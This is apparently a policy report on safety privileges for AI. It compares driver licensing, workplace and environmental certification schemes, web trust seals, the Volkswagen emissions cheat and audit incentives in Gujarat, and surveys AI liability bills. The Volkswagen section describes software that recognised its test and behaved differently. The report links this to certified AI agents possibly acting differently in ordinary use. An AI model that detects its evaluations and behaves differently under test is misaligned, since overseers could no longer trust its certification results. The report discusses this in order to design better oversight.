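New Jersey applies its licensing stages to new drivers of all ages, so nobody can avoid them by waiting. Williams, Chaudhary and Tison (2010), in *Evaluation of New Jersey's Graduated Driver Licensing Program*, found that crashes fell by 16% among 17-year-olds and 10% among 18-year-olds, relative to drivers aged 25 to 59. This fits the waiting explanation. But New Jersey lets nobody drive alone before 17, so many 18-year-olds were still under the night and passenger limits, and those limits alone could have caused the fall. Fatal crashes among 18-year-olds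 fell by only 4%, which is weak evidence of any change.

Masten, Foss and Marshall suggested that the stages also leave teenagers with less practice driving alone. A learner shares the driving with the supervising adult, and may not learn what it is like to be fully responsible for a car. The stages delay driving alone by at least six months, so even teenagers who complete them have less of this experience at 18. Williams and colleagues cite older studies suggesting that New Jersey's 17-year-olds did slightly worse because they started late, although the state's 16- and 17-year-olds together had far fewer crashes than those in neighbouring states.

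The longer learning period does not seem to make people worse drivers. In North Carolina, those who started at 16 under graduated licensing had about 10% fewer crashes than earlier 16-year-old beginners, and the gap lasted for all three years of the study. But they reached 18 with fewer months of driving alone. Waiting to get a licence and starting to drive alone later would both increase the number of inexperienced drivers on the road at that age, and the existing data cannot separate the two effects.

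### Exposure, learning and motivation

Stages could prevent crashes by keeping beginners out of dangerous situations, by letting them learn in easier ones, or by giving them a reason to drive carefully so that they can move up. The evidence is strongest for the first of these.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, separated less driving from better driving by studying two-car crashes in 12 states. Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and let θ be how many times likelier a teenager is than an adult to cause a crash. For each crash between two adults, their model expects:

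crashes between a teenager and an adult = N(1 + θ)

crashes between two teenagers = N²θ

Suppose there is one teenage driver for every ten adults and teenagers are three times as risky. For every 10,000 crashes between adults, there would be 4,000 between a teenager and an adult and 300 between two teenagers. If teenagers drove half as much, these would fall to 2,000 and 75. If they instead drove as safely as adults, the mixed crashes would also fall to 2,000, but there would be 100 between teenagers. The ratio between the types of crash therefore shows whether teenagers are driving less or driving better.

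Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway concluded that the stages reduced crashes among drivers aged 15 to 17 by reducing how much they drove, mainly at night. Their model assumes that teenagers and adults mix evenly on the road, which is doubtful when many teenagers drive to the same school or party. But Gilpin (2018), in *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities*, used a different method and also found little or no effect on deaths per licensed driver. Foss and colleagues, however, cite Zhu and colleagues (2014), who attributed about half of the fall in fatal crashes among 16-year-olds to better driving.

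If low-risk practice makes people better drivers, the benefit should continue after the restrictions end. Gilpin found that the effects disappeared once the rules no longer applied. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway reported preliminary signs of lasting improvement in a 2008 draft, but found none in the published version.

Evidence on supervised practice is mixed. In Masten's dissertation, programmes that required a minimum number of practice hours did no better than those that required none. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2022) cites studies in which crashes in New South Wales fell after the state began requiring 50 hours in 2000, but did not change further after it raised the requirement to 120 in 2007. A randomised trial in Pennsylvania, described in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, may provide better evidence. It will assign 999 learners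 to professional lessons, online hazard training or a comparison course, so it tests training rather than the stages of graduated licensing.

One narrow limit did have a lasting effect. In 2007, New South Wales banned first-year drivers from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am. Before the ban, late-night crashes with several passengers accounted for only 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. Moore and Morris found that the ban cut such crashes by 57%. The same drivers had 44% fewer such crashes in their second year and 24% fewer in their third, when the ban no longer applied.

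The drivers appear to have made fewer of these trips, rather than driving more safely on them. Moore and Morris think the ban shaped the drivers' habits. They support this with their finding that the effect was weaker and less persistent among people who had started driving alone before the ban began.

Police penalised only about 1% of first-year drivers for breaking the ban in its first year, so its effect did not depend on catching many people. An offence brought a fine and left the driver one penalty point short of losing the licence. Moore and Morris value the reduction in crashes at A$738 per first-year driver, and almost all of that benefit went to passengers and other road users. Young drivers gave up some evenings out with friends, but the ban did not detectably reduce how many people got licences.

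There is little evidence that drivers behave better in order to earn the next licence stage. In Masten and colleagues' review, crashes among 16-year-olds were 21% lower in programmes that required a clean record and 20% lower in programmes that did not. The gap was larger among 17-year-olds (15% and 2%), but those figures come from only seven programmes and the difference could be due to chance.

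The New South Wales late-night passenger ban also gave first-year drivers more reason to move up to the next licence, since they could escape the ban by passing the hazard test after a year. Moore and Morris found no increase in the share who moved up as soon as they were eligible. Most first-year drivers apparently did not want to carry friends late at night enough to hurry to the test, so the prospect of being allowed to carry them probably gave them little reason to drive more carefully either.

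### How far stages would work for AI

Much of the protection in a staged system comes from the limits themselves, so a good record under those limits is weak evidence of what will happen when they end. An AI agent that has spent six months drafting payments for a person to approve has not shown that it can safely send them without approval. A grantor could widen the agent's permissions gradually, for example by letting it send small payments first, and keep checking after each change.

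The New South Wales ban suggests that a grantor may not need to restrict everything a new agent does. If a few actions, such as deleting a customer's database, cause most of the serious harm, the grantor could block those and allow the rest. This depends on knowing which actions are dangerous. Road authorities could use years of crash records to work that out, but a grantor may have no such records for a new kind of agent.

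Exemptions need as much attention as the stages. If a platform applied stages only to agents from large developers, customers who disliked the limits might switch to agents from small developers. Accidents would fall among the restricted agents, and the platform might call the scheme a success even as accidents rose among the exempt ones. It would need to count accidents among all agents, just as researchers had to look beyond 16-year-olds to find the rise in crashes among 18-year-olds.

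Waiting periods also suit people better than software. A teenager matures during a year of restricted driving but remains the same person. An AI agent does not become safer just by waiting, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. A year's safety record may then belong to a version no longer in use, a problem that also affects staged permits for driverless cars. A grantor could return each substantially changed version to an earlier stage, but developers might then delay safety fixes to keep their permissions.

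## Audits of programmes that reward certified companies

AI developers are companies, so schemes that rewarded companies are a closer guide than driving licences to how developers might respond to a safety privilege. Unlike a teenager applying for a driving licence, a company can study the test, negotiate with the tester and often pay for the testing. Two American programmes offered businesses lighter inspection in return for a good record, similar to what Utah offers its acne software.

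### Fewer inspections for safer workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. OSHA exempts member sites from routine inspections but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Members may also fly a VPP flag. By the end of 2008 the programme covered 2,174 sites, from chemical plants to post offices, with more than 885,000 workers.

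Nearly all members belong to the top level, called Star. To join it, a site needs a working safety management system, no recent wilful violations, and injury rates below its industry's average. OSHA staff and volunteers who work for existing members spend about four days at the site before OSHA admits it. Afterwards the site reports its injury rates every year, and OSHA revisits it every three to five years.

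Coglianese and Nash point out in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that beating the industry's average injury rate is a modest achievement for workplaces that an OSHA official called "the best of the best". OSHA also loosened the rule, so that a site's three-year average only has to be below the industry's rate for any one of the last three years. In the petroleum industry, the national rate was 2.5 injuries per 100 workers in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A refinery averaging 3.6 would have qualified under the looser rule, even though its average was more than twice the 2001 national rate.

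Small sites can also qualify by luck. If an industry averages 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, a typical site with 50 workers can expect 6 injuries in three years, and one that is 50% more dangerous can expect 9. The more dangerous site still has about a one-in-nine chance of recording fewer than 6. When its injuries later rise to the expected level, its standards will seem to have slipped, even if nothing has changed.

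### Sites that stayed in after deaths

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress. Its 2009 report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, covers 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's regional managers put five of the sites on a year's probation. Five others withdrew, and three were still under investigation. The remaining 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of them had three separate fatal accidents, and another kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death. The programme's files did not record what the regional managers had done about any of the deaths, so OSHA's national office could not check their decisions.

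Thirty-two deaths is not a high number for a workforce of this size. Member sites' employment grew from roughly 500,000 to 900,000 over the period, so about one worker in 100,000 died each year, compared with about four in 100,000 nationally in 2007. The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes farms, fishing boats and other dangerous workplaces that rarely join, and GAO warned that its list of deaths might be incomplete. Still, the deaths are better evidence that OSHA was reluctant to withdraw the privilege than that member sites were unusually dangerous.

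OSHA rarely expelled sites from the VPP. According to Coglianese and Nash, 1,421 sites had left by 2015, but OSHA had terminated only 31 of them and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates. Some of the others may have left before OSHA could remove them.

Injury rates had also risen above the industry average at 12% of sites. One site reported a three-year average injury rate of 10.0, compared with 2.4 for its industry. Another had exceeded its industry's average in each of the previous four years and still had Star status.

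The reported injury rates were unreliable. At 35% of the sampled sites with usable data, they differed from what OSHA found on its visits. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some discrepancies may have been honest mistakes, but some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries. A company can therefore meet a standard based on reported injuries by suppressing reports instead of preventing injuries.

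After 27 years, nobody knew whether the VPP had prevented any injuries. OSHA's main evidence of success was that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. But companies needed a low rate to join, so selection alone could explain the difference. OSHA had never compared members with similar non-members. It commissioned a Gallup survey, but only 34% of members completed it, and GAO judged the results unreliable.

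OSHA charged members no fees, but it had a reason to be lenient. Its national office gave each region a target for new members, and the manager who recruited sites also organised their reviews. The four regions with records going back to 1982 had approved between 83% and 99% of applicants.

In Harrington's model of lighter inspection, firms obey the rules partly because inspectors occasionally check trusted firms and demote the ones that fail. The VPP dropped routine inspections and rarely demoted anyone, so its results are weak evidence of how well a stricter version would work. *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, August 2009) ordered OSHA's regional offices to change how they ran the scheme. OSHA later began marking some sites as inactive while it investigated a death. Even so, its inspector general found in 2013 that 9% of members had injury rates above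 their industry's average.

### Performance Track and its extroverts

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the VPP as a model for Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009. To join, a factory or other facility needed an environmental management system, a good compliance record and a plan for keeping its neighbours informed. It also had to set itself four goals that went beyond the law, or two if it was small. In return, members got publicity, a flag, low priority for routine EPA inspections, less paperwork and permission to store hazardous waste on site for at least twice the usual time.

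Applicants filled in a 29-page form, and the EPA accepted 75% of them without visiting. It made only about 250 visits to the 783 facilities that joined over the programme's life. Otherwise it relied on members' own annual reports.

The EPA called members "top performers" but never compared them with similar facilities that had not applied. When its inspector general made a rough comparison in 2007, 22 of 27 members released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. Only 2 of 30 had met all their goals. The EPA replied that these were "stretch goals" and that members had met more than half of them. That is a fair defence of setting ambitious goals, but it is hard to know when to revoke a privilege if members are expected to miss their goals.

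Coglianese and Nash compared five facilities in the programme with five similar ones that had never applied, matched by industry, size, compliance history and neighbourhood. They found no significant difference in environmental performance. They call the members "extroverts" because their managers were keen to build relationships with regulators and local groups, while managers at the other facilities preferred to keep a low profile.

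Ten facilities are too few to settle the matter, but a larger survey gave similar results. Applicants gave recognition as a top performer an average importance rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 among non-applicants. Both groups rated exemption from inspections at about 3.2. The lighter inspections, the part of the scheme most like a safety privilege, do not seem to be what distinguished applicants from non-applicants. However, only 33% of the applicants and 21% of the comparison group answered the survey.

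Managers at member facilities often described joining as an "easy decision" because they already did most of what the programme required. Those facilities received the privilege largely for work they were already doing. The EPA still listed all members' improvements, including 2.87 billion gallons of water saved, as results of the programme.

The application process had some value, since accepted applicants released far less toxic pollution than rejected ones, even though the EPA had not used toxic releases as a criterion. But the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures, such as discharges to water. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) concludes that members "simply could not be shown to be top performers".

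Performance Track also stayed small, with 547 members when it closed. Coglianese and Nash think this is typical of programmes that offer a substantial reward. Agencies face criticism if they reward an undeserving company, so they make entry harder as the reward grows, and most companies decide the extra reward is not worth the extra trouble. Among the EPA's other voluntary programmes, SunWise required almost nothing of schools, gave them an information pack about sun protection and had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures offered chemical companies quicker regulatory review in return for days of training, and eight had joined.

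This comparison is crude because there are many more schools than chemical companies. The pattern also might not hold for AI, where the reward could be entry to a market closed to everyone else. That would be worth much more to a developer than a flag and fewer inspections.

Lisa Jackson ended the programme in 2009, soon after becoming head of the EPA, saying that it "may not speak to today's challenges". Shortly before her nomination, she had called it "window-dressing" in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* investigation "Green Club an EPA Charade". RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2010) was milder, finding "mixed success" and urging the EPA to keep looking for new approaches. Ending the programme took the reward from good members as well as bad ones. A grantor that does not expel weak members may eventually have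 to end the privilege for everyone.

### Why a dubious company may want a seal most

Private certifiers have a further problem because they often earn money from each certificate. TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose record Chan and colleagues cite as a warning for AI, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most popular websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave each site a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test machine to check for spyware.

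Edelman found that 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Certified sites tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail, but they still did worse when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

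In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

A certification seal can attract untrustworthy sites more than trustworthy ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose a seal persuades 1 extra visitor in 100 to buy from a well-known shop, and 10 in 100 to buy from an unknown one. If both pay the same fee and both can pass the test, the unknown shop has much more to gain. Some unknown shops are honest newcomers, but others are unknown because their customers do not come back. A test keeps dishonest shops out only if passing is harder or more expensive for them than for honest ones.

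Edelman (2006) explains that the seal is valuable to dubious sites because visitors have already seen it on honest ones. The quality of certified sites should therefore decline over time, and the membership lists are consistent with that. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 were. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged the old lists by the sites' later behaviour.

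In reply, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's standard mainly covered privacy policies. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and its policy allowed it to share visitors' details. A test address given to that site received 485 emails a week. The site may have met the standard honestly, but visitors probably thought the seal meant something more. An AI certificate could mislead in the same way if it covered only how a developer handles data but customers took it to mean that the agent was safe.

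A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had better results. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data, or 1%, were untrustworthy, although a number that small could be partly luck. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, so charging applicants does not always lead to bad certificates. But it also examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks were slow, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 seals before it stopped taking applications.

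TRUSTe also did little after certifying sites. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

### The car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested, so more careful laboratory testing would not have caught the company. In the official test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software monitored the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the test. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015. Volkswagen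 said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Carmakers cannot sell a model in the United States without an EPA certificate that it meets emissions limits, so the certificate is a licence rather than a safety privilege, but a company could cheat on a test for either in the same way.

The laboratory measured the emissions correctly and had no reason to favour the company. Repeating the test would have produced the same clean result.

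Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

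Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions still too high. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models. Withholding certification put pressure on Volkswagen without hurting the owners of cars already on the road, as revoking those cars' certificates would have done. A grantor of AI privileges could likewise refuse to certify a developer's next model until the developer explains a discrepancy in the current one.

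The road test worked because the car's software could not detect it and Volkswagen did not control it. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be to check, without warning the developer, how certified agents behave in ordinary use, and compare that with their certification results.

### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors themselves wrote false reports, whereas Volkswagen had deceived an honest tester. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, and for most factories a proper audit should have cost more than that. Some auditors probably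 skipped some of the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 factories, run with the state regulator. A randomly chosen half of the factories kept the old system, and the rest had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A common fund paid these auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

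Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
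| Auditor assigned and paid from the fund | 39% | 14% |

American car models also cluster just past the steps in the fuel tax, but in that case the carmakers had made small improvements. In Gujarat, the rechecks showed that most of the clustering existed only in the reported results. When many applicants barely pass a test, a grantor cannot tell whether they made small improvements or the results are inaccurate without measuring again.

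Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

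Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The measure averaged 191 milligrams per litre at some of these factories, against a limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

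The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution but often stayed over the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. A few very high readings in the other group also increased the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap extreme readings.

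The trial tested all parts of the new arrangement together, so it does not show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also support one another. Without rechecks, factories could still have bribed better-paid auditors. Even with rechecks, auditors known for leniency would still have won business if factories had been allowed to choose them.

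The new arrangement cost about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) more per audit, plus the cost of the rechecks. Money raised for the study paid for it. A permanent scheme could charge the factories instead, as long as the money went through a common fund and no factory could influence who received it. A flat fee from every applicant could finance an AI certifier in the same way.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

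GAO's audit is good evidence of how OSHA ran its programme, including which sites stayed in after a death and how often reported injury rates were wrong. It cannot show how many injuries there would have been without the programme. Edelman's comparison shows that untrustworthy websites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal, but not whether applying for the seal made any website better or worse. The Volkswagen case proves that a large company can build a product that detects when it is being tested, and go uncaught for years. It doesn't show how many companies do this, because only those that were caught are known.

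The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect because factories were randomly assigned to the new arrangement. But it tested a method of checking factories rather than a reward. The factories were trying to avoid penalties, which the regulator already had a record of imposing. Where a regulator ignores the reports, more honest auditing might not reduce pollution at all.

In Gujarat and in the Volkswagen case, reliable results came from people who were not chosen by the company and who took their own measurements without warning it. The Gujarat auditors also had enough money to do the work and nothing to gain from a favourable verdict. Largely unenforced rules helped much less, such as Gujarat's existing limit on how long an auditor could work for one factory and OSHA's existing requirement that its regions review a site after a death. The VPP also shows that officials with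 membership targets can be too lenient even when their agency charges no fee.

No comparable trial has tested whether lighter inspection makes companies safer, although OSHA could have run one. Several of its regional administrators told GAO they lacked the resources to expand the programme much further, so OSHA could have admitted qualified sites in random order and compared injuries at the first sites with injuries at those still waiting, using medical records as well as the companies' own reports. A grantor with more qualified AI developers than it can supervise could do the same, and would learn whether the privilege changed their behaviour before giving it to everyone.

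## Liability relief for certified AI developers

OSHA and the EPA rewarded certified companies with lighter inspection. Several American legislators would instead protect certified AI developers from lawsuits, which would make it harder for people injured by their products to recover damages. The protection ranges from evidence a developer can present to a jury to complete immunity. Connecticut and California have passed laws at the weak end of that range, and bills in Ohio and in Congress would go much further.

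### One lawsuit under different rules

Suppose a doctor uses AI software to choose drug doses. The software doesn't account for a patient's weak kidneys, the doctor follows its recommendation, and the overdose causes $2 million of harm in medical bills, lost earnings and pain. The developer held a certificate covering dosing errors but had never tested the software on patients with kidney disease.

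The patient sues the developer for negligence. In an ordinary American negligence case, she must convince the jury that the developer more likely than not failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the overdose. If the evidence leaves the jury 65% sure, she wins $2 million, leaving aside any share the doctor owes.

Immunity means the court dismisses a patient's claim against the developer once the developer meets the conditions. The court does not consider whether the developer was careless, and the patient can sue only the doctor.

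An affirmative defence requires the developer to prove that it qualifies, for example by showing that its certificate was valid on the day of the harm and that it was following the standard. If the developer succeeds, the claimant gets nothing, however strong her evidence of carelessness. If its records are too poor to prove that it qualifies, the trial continues as usual and she can win on that evidence.

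Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the jury must assume that the developer was careful until a patient who sues produces evidence that it was not. This has a limited effect by itself, because she already had to prove carelessness. If the jury thought it 65% likely that the developer was careless, she would probably still win. The presumption matters much more if the law also raises the standard of proof to "clear and convincing evidence." That standard has no official percentage, but if the jury took it to mean 75%, she would lose.

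A cap on damages limits how much a developer must pay without changing whether it is liable. If a plaintiff proves $2 million in harm and the cap is $500,000, she wins her case but bears the other $1.5 million herself.

The mildest form of relief lets the developer show the jury its certificate. The plaintiff must still convince the jury that her claim is more likely true than not, so she wins the full amount if the certificate lowers the jury's confidence in her claim from 65% to 55%, but nothing if it lowers it to 45%.

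### What Connecticut and California passed

Sources on Connecticut's pilot programme cite two different bills because the legislature passed the scheme twice in 2026. SB 5 became Public Act 26-15. HB 5222 then repealed that version and replaced it with a similar one, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) therefore governs the programme.

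Under that section, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI models. A verified company may present its verification as evidence when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, but only if the state approved the IVO to check for that kind of harm. The company gets no immunity, cap or presumption. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the right to use the verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

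This may add little to existing law, since American courts often let a defendant show that it followed recognised industry standards. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, says verified companies also earn "a trusted seal of approval". If hospitals come to prefer verified software, the seal could be worth more to a developer than the evidence. An early version of SB 5 would have gone further by protecting AI users that followed approved guidelines from parts of the state's privacy and consumer-protection laws, and giving them a chance to correct violations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

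The pilot starts on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. The department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then, few lawsuits over verified models are likely to have reached a jury. The evaluation should show whether companies joined, but probably not whether verification changed verdicts or prevented injuries. The department would have a better chance of finding out later if it recorded each applicant's accidents before and after verification.

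An early version of California's SB 813 offered a stronger reward. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later rewrote the bill around IVOs and dropped the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, so the same group has promoted the idea in both states.

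Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a bill that creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, but the state has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This wording covers any audit that follows a recognised standard, including one that the product failed. A developer that released a product despite a bad report might therefore have to explain the report to a jury. That is fair to the injured person, but it could discourage developers from auditing products they expect to do poorly. Audited products would then look safer than the rest only because developers had chosen not to audit the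 weaker ones.

California lets an IVO charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a bad product. An IVO still has a reason to please clients so that they return, which was part of the problem when factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

### Stronger protection in Ohio and Congress

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as Representative Mathews introduced it, would create a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for products that a licensed IVO has verified. The bill would do much more than make the modest shift in the burden of proof that this term suggests.

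To overcome the presumption, the patient would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer did something on a specific list, which includes reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, breaking a promise to it, hiding a newly discovered risk from it, and failing to make a correction it had prescribed. She would also have to prove that this conduct caused her injury. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Even if she could prove beyond doubt that any careful developer would have tested the software on kidney patients, she would lose unless the IVO had required those tests or the developer had promised to do them. If the IVO had left out the tests by mistake, she would still bear the cost of her injury.

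The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act, 2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer from lawsuits over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents and warn professionals about known failures, but its product would not have to pass a safety test. The first document, a "model card", describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The second, a "model specification", contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training.

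The RISE Act would grant immunity without requiring anyone to verify that the product is safe, so it is not strictly a safety privilege. A developer could openly report that its software often misjudges doses for kidney patients and still be immune, unless a court found the release reckless. The disclosure could help a doctor who reads it and checks those doses by hand, but it would help much less if the software's reasoning were too complicated for the doctor to check. The patient could still sue the doctor, but might be unable to recover damages from anyone if the doctor's reliance on the software was reasonable. If the patient had instead followed a chatbot's dosing advice at home, the Act would not protect the developer, because no professional was involved.

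A developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. A developer that misses the deadline loses the immunity only if the missing update causes the harm. Fraud and knowing misrepresentation remain grounds for a lawsuit.

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, takes the opposite approach by requiring verification without rewarding it. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Only a developer with more than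 $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months.

The IVO would judge both whether the developer's precautions are adequate and whether the developer follows them. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident, caused by misuse such as weapons development or by the model's own actions, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The patient's overdose would fall far below this threshold.

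A developer that failed to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for receiving a bad assessment. But if an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

The IVO itself would be immune from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk audits. This would help all developers, even those no IVO has checked, so it gives them no reason to do well in an assessment. Ordinary negligence lawsuits would continue, because the bill leaves general state law in place.

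| Law or bill | What the developer needs | Effect on the patient's case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Verification that covers dosing | Jury may consider it | Legislature passed it in May 2026; pilot starts October 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Audit to a recognised standard | Jury may consider it | Governor signed it in September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Verification that covers dosing | Proof of ordinary carelessness is not enough | Lapses unless passed by the end of 2026 |
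| RISE Act | Published documents and warnings | Court dismisses it unless the developer was reckless | Lapses unless passed by early January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | IVO assessment, for the largest developers | None | Lapses unless passed by early January 2027 |

According to Fathom, Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 directing a state commission to study IVOs.

### When a verifier loses its licence

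Liability relief depends on the verifier as much as on the developer, because if a court will not examine the developer's conduct, the verifier may be the only outsider to examine it.

Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's licence if a product it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. This would give IVOs a strong reason to be careful, but it would also punish bad luck. Suppose an IVO has verified 20 products, each with an independent 10% chance of causing such a harm each year. The chance of at least one harm in a year is 88%, so even a good IVO would probably lose its licence within a year. The attorney general could let the IVO correct the problem first if the public interest required that, and might have to do so routinely. The automatic penalty would then depend on an official's willingness to act, as it did when OSHA's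 regional managers reviewed sites after a death.

Connecticut may revoke an IVO's approval after such a harm only if the harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This is fairer, but someone has to investigate each accident to find out whether it does, and the department must run the pilot within its existing budget.

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This exception is useful because it rewards the IVO for reporting problems. The IVO would also lose its licence for a misleading plan, a serious departure from its plan, loss of independence, outdated methods or a breach of its duties under the Act.

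None of this would help the patient whose injury exposed a bad verifier. Ohio's bill applies the presumption if a licensed IVO had verified the product at the time of the injury. Revoking the licence afterwards would protect later victims, but this patient would apparently still have to overcome the presumption.

Fathom compares IVOs to financial auditors, who also check private companies against standards that serve the public. Investors can sometimes sue an auditor for careless work, but the FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from claims of carelessness after a catastrophe. The threat of losing its licence would have to deter careless work instead.

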